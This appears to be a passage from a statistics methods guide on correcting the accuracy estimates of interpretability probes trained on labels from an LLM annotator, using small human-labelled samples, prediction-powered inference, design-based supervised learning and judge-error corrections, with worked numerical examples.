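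When a review covers only the yes-or-no labels on which the human and the model disagree, every correction to a human label makes it match the model, so the review can only raise agreement. In Gao and colleagues' study, the senior reviewer also audited labels at random, and changed an annotator's label only on clear evidence. A further safeguard is to show the reviewer both labels without saying which came from the model, and to include conversations on which the two labels match.

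## Correcting probe results with a small human-labelled sample

When people and an annotator model have labelled the same few hundred conversations, the ones they label differently are the most useful for telling whether a probe matches the people or the annotator. Where their labels agree, a probe that reproduces the annotator's labels scores the same as one that reproduces the human labels.

Suppose 500 speakers are nurses or patients, and the readers and the annotator disagree on 85 of them. A probe trained on the annotator's labels matches the annotator on 75 of the 85 and the readers on 10. This is not evidence against the subject model, because a probe learns its annotator's systematic mistakes, and we should expect the same result whatever role the model assigns to these speakers. If the mistakes were random, a good probe would match the readers on most of the 85.

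To interpret the 75, the researcher needs two more classifiers. A text-only classifier, trained on the annotator's labels, shows how many of the annotator's mistakes are predictable from the words. A second probe, trained on human labels, shows whether a classifier can also recover the readers' answer from the activations. The table gives three invented results for the 85 conversations.

| First probe sides with annotator | Text-only classifier does | Probe trained on human labels does | Likely explanation |
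|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 74 | 15 | The annotator's mistakes follow the wording, and the first probe learned them. |
| 75 | 45 | 70 | The subject model may read these messages as the annotator does. |
| 12 | 14 | 10 | Most of the annotator's mistakes are random. |

Only the second row suggests that the subject model makes the same errors as the annotator, and even in that case a better text classifier might have matched the first probe. The subject model's replies to these 85 speakers would be stronger evidence.

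The second probe has to learn from the same 500 human labels that test it. The researcher can split them into five parts, train on four and predict the fifth, and repeat this until every conversation has a prediction. Zrnic and Candès (2023) address a similar shortage of labels in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*. Their method also avoids reserving some labels for training alone, and they show that it is consistently more powerful than one that reserves them. The researcher should also train a copy of the first probe on the annotator's labels for the same 400 conversations in each round. Otherwise, the two probes might differ only because one had more training data.

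With 85 disagreements, the first probe's true rate of matching the annotator is plausibly between 80% and 93%. A better annotator leaves fewer disagreements to test. If there were only 20 and the probe matched the annotator on 15, the range would be 53% to 89%.

### Correcting the accuracy

The same counts can correct the probe's overall score. Suppose the annotator has also labelled 20,000 conversations that the probe did not train on, and the probe matches 94% of those labels. In the human-labelled sample of 500, the probe matches the annotator's label but not the human's in 75 cases, and the human's but not the annotator's in 10. Its accuracy on the sample is therefore 65/500, or 0.13, lower when measured against human labels, so the corrected overall accuracy is $0.94 - 0.13 = 0.81$.

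This is a case of a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) present in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. Let $m$ be 1 if the probe matches the annotator's label for a conversation and 0 if not, and let $h$ be the same for the human label. With $N$ conversations that have only a model label and $n$ that have both, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} m_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i - m_i)$$

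and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{h-m}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_m}{N}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{h-m}$ and $\sigma^2_m$ are the variances of $h-m$ and $m$. The first sum is precise but biased. The second removes the bias, however bad the annotator is, but adds sampling error of its own because it rests on only 500 conversations.

Here are two studies with the same agreement and very different annotators:

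| | Poor annotator | Good annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with 20,000 model labels | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Hits that 500 human labels remove | 75 | 15 |
| Hits that they add | 10 | 5 |
| Corrected accuracy | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Standard error | 0.018 | 0.009 |
| Standard error from the human labels alone | 0.018 | 0.012 |

In the first study, $h-m$ is −1 for 75 conversations, +1 for 10 and 0 for the rest. Its variance is $85/500 - 0.13^2 = 0.153$, so the standard error of its mean is $\sqrt{0.153/500} = 0.0175$. Sampling error from the 20,000 model labels adds almost nothing to this. Scoring the probe on the 500 human labels alone would give a standard error of $\sqrt{0.81 \times 0.19 / 500}$, which is also 0.0175, so the model labels have saved no human work.

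In the second study, the variance is $20/500 - 0.02^2 = 0.0396$, and the standard error falls to 0.009. Reaching that precision with human labels alone would take about 900 conversations, so the 20,000 model labels replace about 400 human ones. Even an unlimited supply of model labels would replace only about 30 more.

The poor annotator disagreed with people on 17% of conversations, and the probe disagreed with people on 19%. With the good annotator, these rates were 4% and 8%. As a rough rule, the correction is worthwhile with two roles when the annotator agrees with people clearly more often than the probe does. Model labels therefore save human work only when they are already good, which the researcher needs human labels to check.

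According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), poor predictions don't improve efficiency, but they don't compromise validity either. With the plain formula above, they can also reduce efficiency. If the human labels removed 95 hits and added 30, the corrected accuracy would again be 0.81, but its standard error would be 0.022, which is larger than with the human labels alone.

A later version of the method avoids this. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, add a parameter $\lambda$ that the procedure sets from the data:

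$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} m_j - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i\right)$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the estimate uses only the human labels, and at $\lambda = 1$ it matches the earlier formula. In the example with 95 and 30, the best $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 is 0. For the poor annotator in the table, it is about 0.5, which lowers the standard error from 0.0175 to 0.0167. The 20,000 model labels then reduce the standard error about as much as 50 more human labels would.

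Another correction starts from the annotator's error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates a judge model's *sensitivity* $q_1$ (how often it accepts a right answer) and *specificity* $q_0$ (how often it rejects a wrong one) from human labels. If the judge accepts a share $p$ of all answers, the corrected share of right answers is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

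The same formula can correct the share of speakers with a given role. Suppose an annotator labels 90% of experts correctly but also labels 30% of non-experts as experts. If 10% of speakers are experts, it will label 36% of speakers as experts, and the formula corrects this to 10%.

This correction is less suited to the accuracy of a probe that copies its annotator. With the poor annotator, the probe matches the model label on 395 of the 405 answers it gets right, but differs from it on only 20 of the 95 it gets wrong. The denominator is then only 0.19, so a small change in agreement has a large effect on the result. If agreement on the 20,000 conversations were 0.93 instead of 0.94 and the two rates stayed the same, the corrected accuracy would drop from 0.81 to 0.76. The first formula would give 0.80.

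### Sampling and the choice of target

The correction works only if the 500 conversations represent the 20,000. A simple random sample does, but researchers who study rare roles often need extra conversations with those roles. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, allow for this with *design-based supervised learning*. Their only requirement for sampling is that researchers know each document's probability of selection and that no probability is zero, or close to it. In its simplest form, their method gives every conversation a corrected score

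$$\tilde h_i = m_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(h_i - m_i)$$

where $\pi_i$ is the probability that conversation $i$ gets a human label, and $R_i$ is 1 if it gets one and 0 if not. The probe's accuracy is the average of these scores.

Suppose the annotator labels 18,000 of the 20,000 speakers as patients and 2,000 as nurses, and the researcher draws 250 from each group for human labelling. Each sampled "patient" then represents 72 conversations and each sampled "nurse" represents 8. If switching to the human labels reduces the probe's hits by 5 among the sampled patients and 40 among the sampled nurses, the total loss is $5 \times 72 + 40 \times 8 = 680$ hits out of 20,000, or 0.034. This lowers the probe's accuracy from 0.94 to 0.906. A researcher who forgot the weights would subtract 45/500 and report 0.85.

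In their full method, Egami and colleagues replace $m_i$ with a prediction of the human result, made from the model label and other features of the document. They train the predictor on human-labelled documents from other parts of the data. For a probe, the other features might include the annotator's confidence and the length of the message.

They tested the method on real datasets, and one task was to estimate how common each category was. The model labels came from flan-ul2, an older open model, and each dataset had 100 human labels. The last three columns give the typical error of the estimate in percentage points.

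| Dataset | Accuracy of model labels | Model labels only | Human labels only | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77.6% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70.3% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 56.6% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Hate speech | 35.9% | 10.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

The correction's gain over using human labels alone shrinks as the model labels get worse, as in the two invented studies. The correction was equivalent to adding about 35 human labels on misinformation and about 4 on toxicity. On emotion, estimates from uncorrected labels had the smallest error, but their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 67% of the time. Even with 90% accurate labels, the 95% intervals in a simulated regression by Egami and colleagues contained the true value only 40% of the time.

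The probe and the annotator must also be independent of the data used for the estimate. Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that the predictions come from a system fitted to other data. If the researcher trained the probe on the 20,000 conversations, it might match 98% of the labels for those conversations but only 94% of the labels in the human sample. The formula would then give $0.98 - 0.13 = 0.85$, which is four points too high. Using the 500 human-labelled conversations to choose the annotator's prompt could also bias the result.

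Finally, the correction estimates how well the probe agrees with the human labels. If those labels record perceived roles, 0.81 is the probe's accuracy at predicting perceived roles, and the standard error does not account for the readers' mistakes.

Comparing two classifiers requires a separate correction for each. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparisons are more fragile than single estimates, because a correction that suits one model may not suit another. Suppose a probe matches 94% of the model labels and a text-only classifier matches 92%. In a sample of 500 items, replacing the model labels with human labels gives the probe 65 fewer matches and the text-only classifier 40 fewer. Their corrected accuracies are then 81% and 84%. The probe seemed better only because it reproduced more of the labelling model's mistakes.

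### False conclusions from model labels

Researchers often use labels to test whether two groups differ, and an annotator that errs more on one group can create a false difference. Suppose the annotator from the earlier example, which finds 80% of native experts and 50% of non-native ones, never mislabels a non-expert. If 20% of each group are experts, it will label 16% of native writers and 10% of non-native writers as experts. With 2,000 writers in each group, this false difference is highly statistically significant, and more data would make it more significant.

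Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors change a conclusion. They had 18 models produce 13 million labels for 37 labelling tasks from published social science. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, once with the human labels and once with each model's labels.

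GPT-4o's labels showed a significant difference in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show one, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed its direction 4% of the time. The overall error rate, which gives equal weight to the two kinds of case, was 31% for the best models, 50% for the smallest, and 53% for labels assigned at random.

These figures depend partly on the significance threshold. A result counts as an error if the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's labels give 0.06, though the two hardly differ. Errors were most common near the threshold but remained frequent far from it. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better, but the researchers removed items on which human annotators disagreed, which probably made the labelling easier.

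Common signs of label quality gave little protection against wrong conclusions. In one task, some labels had an F1 of 0.93 but led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Agreement between human annotators did not predict the risk, and a model that passed the alternative annotator test could still give unreliable conclusions. Few-shot examples and more detailed prompts explained almost none of the variation in errors. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, researchers could choose at least one combination of model and prompt that produced a statistically significant difference. A probe study should therefore report every annotator and prompt that the researchers tried.

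Baumann and colleagues also tested remedies. Mixing human and model labels without a correction gave false positives in 30–38% of cases, compared with about 10% for 100 human labels alone. Corrections such as design-based supervised learning also reduced false positives, but they missed real differences up to 60 percentage points more often than the uncorrected mixture. With 1,000 human labels, using only those labels gave the best balance of errors on average.

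This seems to conflict with the gains Egami and colleagues found. But the two studies measured different things, and a modest gain in precision may not change which results are significant. Baumann and colleagues also drew their human samples from the data that supplied the reference conclusions. In some tasks, 1,000 labels were more than half of those data, which gave human labels alone an advantage they would not have with 500 labels out of 20,000. Still, both studies support reporting the result from the human labels alone beside the corrected one.

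### Choosing which labels to recheck

A researcher may prefer to repair the labels before training a probe on them, but asking more models about each doubtful label can make the labels worse if the models share a bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about judges that compare pairs of texts. In their verdicts, quality and the judge's preferences about presentation are "perfectly confounded", so separating them requires an outside assumption.

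Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, propose a way to choose the next check on a label. For each label, their system tracks the joint probability that the label is right and that a shared bias is present. It can accept the label, ask a reviewer whether the label is right, get a fresh label, send the case to a more reliable arbitrator, or leave it unresolved. It chooses the option with the lowest expected loss, counting both the cost of further checks and the penalty for a wrong label.

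The paracetamol message shows why the joint probability matters. Suppose the current label is "doctor", with a 50% chance of being right. Without a shared bias, reviewers support a right label 73% of the time and a wrong one 27% of the time. If they all take "qds" as a sign of a doctor, they support the wrong label 73% of the time too. When 15 of 20 reviewers then support "doctor", a method that treats the reviews as independent will put the probability that the label is right above 99.99%. But these reviews are just as likely if the label is wrong and the reviewers share the bias as if the label is right and they don't. If the researcher initially gave the bias a 30% chance, the probability that the label is right stays near 70%, however many reviewers the researcher adds.

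Yang and colleagues prove that a fresh label can distinguish between the two explanations if the bias affects fresh labels differently from reviews. In the nurse example, the fresh label might come from a person, or from an annotator that sees "four times a day" instead of "qds".

The evidence for JABER is modest. The researchers tested it on 40 factual claims, eight of which began with the wrong label, and gave the reviewers misleading background information. JABER corrected every error, but so did three simpler methods, at 3% to 44% higher cost. A method that fixed the order of checks in advance also corrected every error, at the same cost as JABER. When the researchers lowered the penalties for wrong and unresolved labels, JABER cost 19% more than one of the simpler methods.

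Repeated checks can add almost no information. In another of their datasets, which consists of deliberately difficult comparisons of chatbot replies, later judgments agreed with the first choice 68.8% of the time when it was right and 68.5% of the time when it was wrong. Paying for more judgments cost more than accepting the first label.

Rechecking also affects the correction for the probe. The researcher must put the 500 conversations in the human sample through the same checks as the other 20,000 before comparing the annotator's labels with the human ones. If the human labels replace the annotator's in those 500 first, $h$ and $m$ will be identical there, so the correction will be zero and the probe's result will stay at 0.94.
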